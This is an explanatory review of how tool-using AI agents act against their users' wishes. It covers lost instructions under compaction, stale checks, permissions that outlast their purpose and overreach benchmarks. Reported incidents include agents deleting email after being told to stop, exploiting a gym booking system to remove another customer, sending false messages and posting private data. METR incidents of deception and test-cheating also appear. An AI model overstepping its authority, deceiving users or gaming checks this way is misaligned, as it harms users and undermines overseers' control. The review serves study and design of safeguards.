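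Putting the rule in the system prompt worked as well as pinning it, because the software keeps the system prompt during compaction. This works for a company that knows its rules in advance, but most users give instructions during the work. Keeping the oldest message and deleting later ones also prevented violations in Chen's tests, where the rule came first, but it would not protect a rule given in the middle of the conversation.

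Salle and colleagues tested saving the full history to a file and included the file's location in the summary, so that the agent could go back to the original text. This did not improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not report whether the file helped agents follow their rules. It may do little for a forgotten rule, because an agent that no longer has the rule in its context has no particular reason to look for it.

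When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on the research papers, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning before summarising lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount but had no such effect on Opus. A method that works with one model may fail with another, and developers would have to test separately for task scores and for whether rules survive summarising.

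An agent needs to link each instruction to any message that later replaces it. Without that link, compaction can drop a correction and leave the outdated instruction in place. Suppose the traveller first asks for a Monday flight and later changes it to Thursday. If the software keeps her first request word for word and summarises everything after it, the summary may omit the change. The agent then has a clear instruction to book Monday and no sign that she withdrew it. InterruptBench includes such corrections but does not study compaction, while the compaction experiments mostly use rules that stay the same. Salle and colleagues propose a harder test for future work, using long sessions in which the user's instructions change.

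## Experiments on checking facts and permission before acting

An agent with the right instruction and an accurate record can still act on outdated facts, because the record may change while the agent is deciding. Suppose the traveller's agent opens her calendar at 10:00, finds Friday free and spends five minutes comparing fares. At 10:02 she adds her father's operation to Friday, and at 10:05 the agent moves her flight to Monday. The agent could have caught the change by checking the calendar again just before moving the flight. A better memory system would not have helped, because the agent correctly remembered what it had read.

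### The gap between looking and acting

Security researchers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem when a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. Agents are prone to this because the model has to read the result of one tool call before it can write the next, which leaves a gap between the check and the action. Attackers can deliberately change something in that gap, but the ordinary activity of other people and programs can cause the same error.

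In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for gaps between checking a fact and acting on it in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. They examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each of the 66 ordinary tasks that required at least two calls. A task counted as vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same. They found that 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable, but did not estimate how often such information changes between calls in real use. In the messaging tasks, the vulnerable pairs of calls were 1.7 seconds apart on average.

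Rewriting the users' prompts to discourage such plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor, which judged pairs of tools from their descriptions, caught only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent produced. Fusing the two calls into a single tool worked better and cut the gap between looking and acting to 0.07 seconds. This removes the model's reasoning between the two steps, so it suits decisions that a fixed rule can make.

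Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of vulnerable runs fell from 12% to 8% when all three methods were combined. They do not explain why the starting figure is so far below the 85% of tasks they labelled vulnerable by hand. The 12% may count only what the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, which is 12% of 66 tasks. If so, the true rate was much higher, and the improvement comes to about three tasks.

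### Clicks on a screen that has changed

The gap is longer for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent takes a screenshot, reasons about it, and then clicks or types. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average delay of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They call an action stale if

v(a, o) = 1 but v(a, s) = 0

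where o is the screen the agent saw, s is the screen when the action takes effect, and v is 1 if action a is valid on that screen and 0 if not. The definition excludes clicks that were wrong from the start. In one example, an agent playing a colour-matching game chooses the cyan square, but the squares rotate during the 5.8 seconds it takes to produce the click, which would have landed on orange.

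Su and colleagues ran two unmodified agents three times on 100 OSWorld tasks and estimated staleness from screen recordings. About 17% of each agent's steps were stale. The stronger agent still completed 66% of the tasks, so many of these errors must have been harmless or easy to correct, such as a missed click on a menu. Other errors, such as accidentally clicking "Pay", may be impossible to undo.

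One safeguard is to compare the area around the target with the earlier screenshot just before each click, and to let the agent decide again if it looks different. An existing method of this kind reduced stale steps from 17.4% to 12.2% for the stronger agent, but the agent's success rate on 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages fell from 39.5% to 33.3%. Su and colleagues attribute the fall to harmless refreshes, which a pixel comparison cannot distinguish from changes that invalidate the click. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because the unmodified agent also scored 33.3% when they rebuilt its fixed two-second pause in their own software and ran it again. A difference of this size can therefore arise without any pixel check.

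The researchers' own method, NightWatch, uses a small model with 0.8 billion parameters to monitor the screen continuously and check fixed conditions, such as whether the target is still visible or a dialogue box has appeared. Simple rules then cancel the agent's reasoning, discard its pending action, or make it look at the screen again once it stops changing. With NightWatch, the stronger agent's share of stale steps fell to 8.3% on the desktop tasks, and its success rate on the web tasks rose to 44.2%. When the researchers removed only the rule that discards actions, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

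On the desktop tasks, NightWatch discarded only 0.03 actions per task and interrupted the agent's reasoning roughly once every two tasks. Most of the reduction probably came from better timing, because an agent that waits for a page to finish loading is less likely to base its plan on something that is about to move. The method does not help when the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, because every new observation is out of date before the agent can use it.

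### Blocking any change or only harmful ones

Databases allow a cleaner test of which changes should stop an action, because researchers can define exactly what makes the action safe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) built a test system called ShiftGuard with 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone access. While an agent's request was pending, another program changed the data. Some changes made the request unsafe, and matching changes left it safe.

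In the main example, an agent is preparing to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, so that others will use it. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows promotion, and that the record is at version 17. Before the agent acts, someone adds an audit entry, which moves the record to version 18 but leaves the snapshot eligible. If the snapshot had failed a new validation, the record would also be at version 18, but promoting the snapshot would be a mistake.

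A version check compares the version numbers and blocks the action in both cases. A predicate check ignores the version and tests the conditions that make the action safe: the snapshot has passed validation, it is intact, policy allows promotion and nobody has promoted it already. A global check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed.

| Change before the agent acts | Global check | Version check | Predicate check |
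|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Audit entry added, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Monitoring note written elsewhere, version stays 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues tested each check in 3,520 runs on a real PostgreSQL database, using scripted requests. Of these runs, 1,600 had a harmful change, 1,600 had a harmless one and 320 had no change. The next table gives the results as counts, calculated from the reported percentages.

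| Check | Harmful actions stopped (of 1,600) | Harmless actions blocked (of 1,600) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Separate check, then write | 0 | 0 |
| Global check | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Version check | 1,600 | 1,280 |
| Predicate check | 1,600 | 0 |

The version check stopped every harmful action but also 80% of the harmless ones. The importance of this drawback depends on how often harmless changes occur, and this experiment used equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes by design. In a further test, 16 programs wrote to the database at random moments while agents worked. The version check unnecessarily blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the programs' changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. At the 70% level, agents safely completed 33.5% of attempts under the version check, compared with 77.8% under the predicate check.

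The traveller's calendar probably resembles the busier database. A version check would stop the rebooking whenever she added a dentist's appointment or renamed a meeting, while a predicate check would test only whether anything in the calendar requires her to arrive before Monday.

### Making the check part of the action

A separate check before the write stopped none of the harmful actions, even though it tested the right conditions, because the researchers had timed each change to fall between the check and the write. The version and predicate checks avoided this problem by having the database test the condition and write the result in one step.

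The separate check looks safer in the random-timing test. With 16 programs writing and 10% of changes harmless, agents that checked nothing made unsafe writes in 66% of attempts. Agents that checked just before writing made them in at most 0.2% of attempts under any condition tested. An assistant that rereads a calendar just before changing a flight would therefore avoid most of the danger, even though an airline's booking system cannot lock the traveller's calendar. The remaining risk matters more for systems that perform millions of actions or whose errors are very serious.

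A version check can also fail if it relies on the agent to report the version it read. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 requests in which three small language models had to state that version. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its requests. If a model had read version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change had meanwhile raised the record to 18, the numbers matched and the database accepted the write. Unsafe writes were accepted this way in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's requests and 4.9% of requests overall. When the surrounding software recorded the version at the time of reading, the database accepted no unsafe writes.

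The models' stated confidence fell in the highest of ten bands in 87% of requests, but it predicted whether the action was safe only about as well as chance, so it could not replace a check. This is unsurprising, because the change was not visible to the models.

### Conditions missing from the check

A predicate check can catch only the hazards that its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues wrote five further hazards that their lists did not cover and ran each 20 times. The predicate check let every one through. In one, an agent granted someone a role based on an expired approval. The check confirmed that the record was marked "approved" but did not test whether the approval had expired.

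The version check stopped three of the five hazards, including the expired approval, because they changed the record it checked. It missed the other two because the relevant change was in another table. In one, a file was safe to delete when the agent looked, but a new job then began to depend on it, and the system recorded that dependency separately. The traveller's agent would have the same problem if news of the operation arrived by email. Her calendar would not change, so neither a version check nor a predicate check on it would stop the Monday flight.

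The list of conditions is a proxy for whether the action is acceptable, and it can omit something that matters, just as the fare omits the arrival date. A version check catches changes that nobody anticipated, but it also stops many harmless actions. A system could combine the two by letting an action proceed when the version is unchanged, blocking it when a listed condition fails, and asking the principal when the record has changed in some unlisted way. Zheng and colleagues did not test this combination.

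Adding a missing condition may not be enough if another program controls the fact being checked. When the researchers added a test for new dependencies, it caught those already on record but missed every one that another program was still writing. The test became reliable only when both the agent's program and the other program had to lock the file's record before proceeding. Locking added a negligible delay of about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion, but it required changing both programs.

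### What agents do after a block

An agent may retry a request that has been blocked. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models notices about 1,839 blocked requests, none of which would have been safe to repeat, and varied the content of the notices.

| Information in the notice | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, plus a copy of the record that may be outdated | 48.2% |
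| The version has changed, plus the current record | 26.6% |
| A safety condition has failed, plus the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition has failed, plus its current value | 1.6% |

Much of the improvement came from explaining why the action was blocked, in addition to supplying current facts. Llama-3.2-3B repeated the blocked action in 86.7% of cases when it had the current record but was told only that the version had changed. It repeated the action in 4.6% of cases when the notice named the failed condition. The models often did not infer why a fact in the record ruled out their plan, much as the assistants in STALE recognised changed facts without acting on them. These models have at most about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may need less explanation. The predicate check has an advantage here because it identifies which condition failed.

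### Permission that outlasts its purpose

The expired approval is a simple case of what *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls authorization decay, in which permission that was once valid becomes outdated, excessive or ambiguous as work proceeds. The task may be finished, the user may have changed her instructions, or a file may have become more sensitive since she granted access to it. The agent's legal authority may then have ended, but the software can usually still act.

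It can do so because online services normally check an access token, a digital credential that shows which account the holder may use and what kinds of action the holder may take. Suppose the traveller gives her agent a one-year token for her airline account so that it can book a trip in March. By April the trip is over, but the token still lets the agent change her summer holiday. The airline can verify that the token is genuine, unexpired and valid for changing bookings, but it cannot tell that she granted the token for a different trip.

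Shorter-lived tokens only partly solve this problem. A token that lasts an hour may still outlast a ten-minute task, or expire halfway through a two-hour one. The agent must then renew it, and Surapani and colleagues point out that renewal may not re-establish what the permission was for. An action that was acceptable at the start of a task may also become unacceptable later. They recommend that systems also record when the user approved the task, how far the work has progressed, how often the agent has used the permission, and whether anyone has withdrawn it.

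*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers what should happen to a user's permission when the agent's model, tools or memory later change, or when the agent passes work to other agents. It proposes that each permission specify which changes leave it valid. Any other change would suspend the permission, even if the agent's next action were minor. A good track record would not be enough to restore it, partly because the evidence of success often comes from the agent's own sessions.

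*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, adds that usually no mechanism detects when the consent behind a permission has lapsed. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers address what agents are authorized to do. Surapani and colleagues also reviewed existing sources (89 of them) rather than running an experiment, so they explain how permission decays but do not measure how often agents still use it afterwards.

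ShiftGuard measures one narrow case, in which software checks permission with a separate service and then writes to a database. In 9.1% of all runs with that arrangement, another program withdrew permission between the two steps and the database still accepted the write. At random timings, the rate was at most 0.5%. The gap between the check and the write lasts a fraction of a second, whereas permission for a March flight may go unchecked for months.

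### Completing the task and exceeding its scope

Agents also exceed permission that is up to date. In one task from AuthorizationBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent uses her account to post a reply that includes sensitive code, then reports the correct solution. It completes the task, but it did not need to post on the forum to read it.

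Agents overstepped about as often in the runs they completed (19.1% of 6,327) as in those they did not (about a fifth of 537). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of tasks, yet the rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. A company that chose an agent by its completion rate would not see this difference.

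More reasoning did not reduce overstepping overall, which occurred in 19.3% of runs at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one. The surrounding software had some effect, as GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs with two of the software packages and 19% with the third. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures from the instructions or surroundings led to more overstepping (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%).

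Training an agent only to complete tasks and avoid harm would therefore leave the scope of its authority out of its proxy objective. Drawing on research on reward hacking, Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that separate software should enforce an agent's limits, since the agent's own objective is not a dependable guide to what its principal has authorised.

Agents that consulted the principal overstepped less often, and the association remained when Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, software, reasoning setting and subject area. The odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in runs where the agent consulted the principal. But the principal in these runs was a language model with a fixed intention. It answered every question and refused any proposal outside the agent's scope. A human principal may be too busy to answer, change her mind or approve something she did not want.

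The benchmark also limits each task to five minutes, so it provides little evidence about permission that becomes outdated over weeks. Because it counts only the forbidden actions that its designers listed in advance, an agent could overstep in other ways without affecting its score.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested real people instead of an ideal principal. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

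One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, a language model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The table shows what happened to the 245 overreaching actions in this third group.

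| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the user approved | 66, after the user refused |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The rules blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% when people decided on every action and 54% when a model referred some of them. The difference from deciding every time was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model's review was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, which weakens the random assignment, but the original sample gave a similar result.

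"Never" rules also blocked 11 required actions out of 385, or about 3%. The number is small mainly because people rarely chose "never". Someone who chose it for all four categories would have blocked all seven overreaching actions, but also six of the 11 required ones. Like a version check, a rule for a whole category cannot distinguish an airport ride from a lounge pass, because both cost money.

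However, breadth does not fully explain people's reluctance. Both actions that read private information were overreaching, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any acceptable action, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants did not know in advance what would come up that day. Overall, they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the moment of action.

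### What an approval shows

Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because people approved them. The rule-writers approved two-thirds of those they were asked about, while people who decided on every action approved 40%. Part of this gap could be because the rules had already removed actions that people would have refused. But even if the rule-writers would have refused every overreaching action they were not asked about, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Yan did not collect people's reasons, so the cause of the higher approval rate is unclear. Haste does not obviously explain it, since the rule-writers took about nine seconds per request and the others about eight.

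Some of these approvals may have been sensible. All 31 rule-writers who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm the flight said yes. The call went beyond the day's tasks, but an action is not unwanted if an informed principal approves it just before it takes effect. By that standard, the 40% figure understates how well the rules protected people from unwanted actions.

Other approvals are less likely to reflect settled wishes. Before the day began, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle examples of each kind of action. The rule-writers later approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions of kinds for which they had answered "never". They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may have taken less care because no real money or messages were at stake. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, even though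 some groups were better protected than others.

The reviewing model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved them 46% of the time, so better detection would not have solved this problem. Automatic enforcement can also fail. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools into categories from their descriptions, and simulated "never" rules based on those categories missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. The main study avoided such errors by using categories that Yan had checked beforehand.

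### How often to ask

The people who decided on every action approved about 94% of the required actions and refused about 60% of the overreaching ones. Asking principals like these is less useful than asking one who always answers correctly. With these approval and refusal rates, asking in the earlier example of an ageing request would be worthwhile from day 5 to day 8 instead of from day 3 to day 15. The comparison is rough because the study's overreaching actions were often minor and some approvals were probably not mistakes.

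Frequent requests may also make people less careful. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead users to approve requests mechanically, which is often called approval fatigue, and encourage them to give broad permissions that the system remembers. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, five of which the user would not want. At eight seconds each, reviewing them all takes about 13 minutes. If the user refuses 60% of the unwanted actions, she stops three, but if fatigue reduces that to 40%, she stops only two. Asking about only 20 actions, including four of the unwanted ones, would take less than three minutes, and if she stayed alert enough to refuse 60% of those four, she would stop 2.4 on average.

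Yan's study lasted about 11 minutes on a single day, so it cannot show how quickly fatigue develops. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but writing the rules took about half a minute, and the total time saved was too small to be statistically reliable. Over many days the saving would probably grow, since people would not have to write the rules again. But the rules would also get older, and a "never ask again" chosen in January would still apply in March.

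Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk. An agent could read low-risk information with a narrowly scoped token and a log of its actions, while the service that holds the data would check medium-risk actions. The user would decide on payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. When asking for approval, the agent should state exactly what it will do and what information led to that decision, and let the user approve the action once, narrow it or change the details. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If the user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could also suggest a rule for that recipient alone.

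A narrower rule of this kind works like a predicate check on permission. The traveller could let her agent change the March flight whenever the new one is cheaper and arrives by Thursday, with the permission expiring at the end of the trip. The agent could then take a cheaper Thursday seat without asking her, but the Monday seat would fail the check. If the surgeon moved the operation up to Wednesday, however, a Thursday flight would still pass, and the agent would not ask her about it unless the system was notified that her deadline had changed.

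## Reports of deployed agents acting against their users' wishes

Users of real agents have lost email and received goods they did not want. In Yan's study, the assistant was imaginary, so nobody lost anything by approving the wrong action. The five cases below are based on the most direct accounts available, usually the user's own.

### Email deleted after an instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to help clear her inbox. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model work in a user's accounts and take instructions by chat. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to," but it began deleting email anyway.

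Yue's screenshots, as Willison describes them, show that between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It kept running commands, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By then, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

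Yue says the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the software summarises the agent's history, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her explanation is plausible, because compaction had the same effect on agents in Chen's experiments. It also fits the list of messages to keep, which suggests that the information needed to continue the task had survived. But CoClaw, an unofficial site, points out in *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* that there are no public session logs, full transcript or analysis from OpenClaw's developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the summary omitted the instruction. CoClaw also relays press reports that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, which could have contributed.

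Compaction is a poor explanation for why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. She sent those orders while it was already deleting, so the summary that dropped her first instruction could not have dropped them too. The software may have held her messages until the agent finished a series of commands, or the model may have read them and carried on; the screenshots are consistent with both.

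When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have written this reply whether or not the rule was in its context window during the deletions. The reply therefore doesn't necessarily contradict her explanation, though it appears to. The agent also saved a new rule in its memory, to show a plan and get approval before acting. That will help only if the software includes the rule in the model's context when it next handles her email.

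### A duplicate snowboard

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and their answers went into their agents' system prompts. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. When the employees met to exchange the goods, one man found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

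Anthropic concedes that a person probably would not have bought the same snowboard twice, but also finds the accuracy with which the agent modelled its user's preferences uncanny. A taste for a particular snowboard is good evidence that someone would like to buy it, but only until he has one. The agent seems to have used the user's taste as a proxy for the value of the purchase, and the proxy failed because he already owned the snowboard.

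It is less clear whether the agent had been told that he already owned a snowboard. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and did not always produce much detail, so his snowboard most likely never came up. Anthropic does not say whether it did, but if so, the agent bought a second one anyway. Comparing his purchases across the four versions of the market that Anthropic ran would not settle the question, because his agent worked from the same interview in all four.

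A short message before the purchase would have prevented the mistake under either explanation. Anthropic deliberately left out that step and says the arrangement does not reflect how it thinks people should use agents in the real world. An agent that cannot ask about a missing fact may also invent one. In one negotiation, an employee's agent apologised for a slow reply and blamed a move to a new home, which it had apparently made up. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online.

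### A keyboard sale under an "Always" permission

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026 and let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, deal with the buyers. He told the Associated Press that within a day Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer his home address (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times). Robb knew nothing about the sale until the buyer turned up late at night and Muse messaged the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

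He later learned that he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before it accepted an offer or shared the address. According to Mint, Meta says that Muse did not breach any privacy controls, but the company plans to make the permission prompt clearer. Yan's participants had mostly chosen "ask" rather than "always allow".

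Mint reports that Muse accepted $600 for the keyboard and mentions a separate error in how it displayed a price. The Los Angeles Times gives no price for the keyboard. It reports that Muse seemingly suggested Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item, and that Meta acknowledged this as the agent's error. These accounts do not establish that Muse sold the keyboard below Robb's limit.

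The broad permission explains the sale and the address, but not the message to the buyer, which was false because Robb was not there to meet him. An agent can have permission to send messages without knowing where its principal is. Muse could have asked Robb whether he was at home or told the buyer that it did not know. The deal looked genuine to the buyer, just as the request from the traveller's usual account looked genuine to the airline in the earlier example.

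Narrower permissions would have helped Robb, but they protect only against the actions they cover. Mint also carries a Wall Street Journal story about Shane Mac, a startup chief executive who gave an agent called Grok Bot read-only access to his bank accounts. This kept the agent from spending his money but did not restrict where it could send what it read, and it posted a screenshot of his balances to his company's Slack. Mac said that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and mishandled an ambiguous instruction.

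### A dinner booked over other plans

The same Wall Street Journal story describes Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco who uses an agent made by the startup Instinct to shop, order cars and book flights. On a trip to New York, she asked it to handle her dinner reservations. It told her it had booked a table for a night when she already had other plans, which she says it knew about. The restaurant had a no-show fee of $50 per person. Benning had the agent cancel and ask the restaurant to waive the fee, and the restaurant agreed.

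If her account is right, the agent had access to her plans, but the software may not have put them in the model's context window when the agent made the booking. Better retrieval would fix that fault, but it would not help if the plans were in the context window and the model ignored them, as models often did with changed facts in STALE.

Benning's agent made another mistake that is easier to explain. She had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same site. It chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve the order. She never approved it, but the order went through. According to Benning, the agent sends such a link for anything that involves a credit card, and it could bypass approval this time because the payment came from store credit.

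The safeguard apparently checked the payment method rather than whether the agent was about to buy something. Credit-card use is a good proxy for spending only when the customer has no other way to pay. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in their predicate checks, which let through any hazard missing from the list of conditions.

### Another customer removed from a waitlist

Andrew Bird, who runs a company in Melbourne that uses AI to create documents, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book Pilates classes that were often full. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian summary of BBC reporting, dates the events to April 2026. The agent first got around the booking system's normal limits and enrolled him in classes months ahead. Bird then raised the possibility of moving up the waitlist for an upcoming class. The agent exploited another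 weakness in the system to remove the person in first place, which moved Bird from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to undo this, it could not.

Bird's place on the list is a clear example of a proxy. The agent improved it by cancelling another customer's place, which Bird says he never intended. The agent had accurate information about the list, so more recent information would not have changed what it did. ASD, the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, connects the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention (ASD, 2026).

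Accounts of Bird's request differ. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while A1.ro reports that he asked whether it could. The difference matters because an agent that treats a question as an instruction has exceeded its scope before it chooses a method. The agent had also told Bird how it obtained the earlier bookings, and if he did not object, his silence may have looked like approval of similar methods.

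TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* attributes the incident to the fact that nobody had told the agent what counted as cheating. The writer now adds an instruction to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This is better than banning one loophole at a time, because the user does not have to foresee which loophole the agent will find. However, compaction could remove this instruction, as it may have removed Yue's.

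The published accounts are based on Bird's own, and he has since deleted his blog post about the incident without explaining why. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* adds that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to a request for comment. So although the report is detailed, nobody with access to the records has publicly confirmed it.

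### Classifying the five cases

The table gives the best classification of each case and the main reason to doubt it.

| Case | Classification | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Lost instruction | Compaction is her own explanation and does not account for the ignored orders to stop |
| Duplicate snowboard | Missing fact, probably | The man may have mentioned his snowboard in the interview |
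| Keyboard sale | Over-broad permission | The false message to the buyer must have another cause |
| Dinner reservation | Known fact not used | The software may not have shown the model her plans |
| Gym waitlist | Partial goal | Bird's request may have been only a question |

None of the five cases clearly shows a partial goal combined with an outdated fact. The snowboard purchase comes closest, because the agent may have judged it by taste alone and not known about the first snowboard, which made the second pointless. But the agent probably lacked that fact rather than having an outdated version of it, and the partial goal is inferred from a single purchase. Testing that inference would require telling the agent about the first snowboard and seeing whether it still bought the second.

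No case clearly involves an outdated fact on its own, either. That is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because a mistake based on an old address or preference looks ordinary and is less newsworthy than a stranger at the door. The user may also blame herself for not updating the information. The traveller in the earlier example, whose agent moved her flight because of a note from January, might complain to the airline instead.

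In four of the cases, the agent could have given its principal a chance to prevent the unwanted action by describing it immediately beforehand. In the fifth, Yue had asked the agent to do this, but her protection depended on the agent retaining that instruction, and its access to the mailbox let it delete messages without her consent. If the email service had required her approval for each deletion, compaction could not have removed the requirement, though she would still have had to read the requests carefully.

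### METR's database of incidents

A larger collection might show which failures are common, depending on how its compilers chose the entries. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which AI agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR began it for a risk report covering February to March 2026 and adds cases as it finds them. The latest total is 44, which METR's page gave in June and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* repeated in August.

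The 44 incidents come from these sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

METR chose the 18 incidents from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it had judged to be cheating, picking the most interesting after a quick review. An AI agent searched public documents for the next 24, and METR included every individual incident that the documents described in enough detail. It believes most of those 24 happened during real use. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

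METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

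METR counts only agents that acted knowingly, so the database mostly covers agents that had evidence of what the user wanted and did something else. This makes it a poor source of cases caused by outdated or missing facts. An agent that buys a second snowboard because it does not know about the first would not qualify, nor would Yue's agent if compaction did remove her instruction.

The numbers also don't allow comparisons between models. Thirteen incidents involve Claude Mythos Preview and one involves Claude Opus 4.6, but this partly reflects how much Anthropic published about each model. A company that disclosed nothing would have no incidents from its own documents. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents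 that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user-reported incidents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and only 6% as reward hacking, and a report could have several labels. The site describes its entries as "Reports, not verified events" and rates about four in five as negligible or minor. The total is some 80 times METR's because the site accepts what users post, while METR requires a detailed account of an agent that acted clearly against the user's intention. Neither total is an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

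### Why incident reports do not give rates

An agent's failure rate is the number of unwanted actions divided by the number of all actions. Reports cover an unknown fraction of the unwanted actions and don't show how many actions there were in total. Suppose two agents each make an unwanted purchase once in 10,000 tasks, but the first carries out a million tasks a week and the second 10,000. If one in ten affected users posts about it, there will be about ten reports a week about the first agent and about one every ten weeks about the second, although they are equally reliable.

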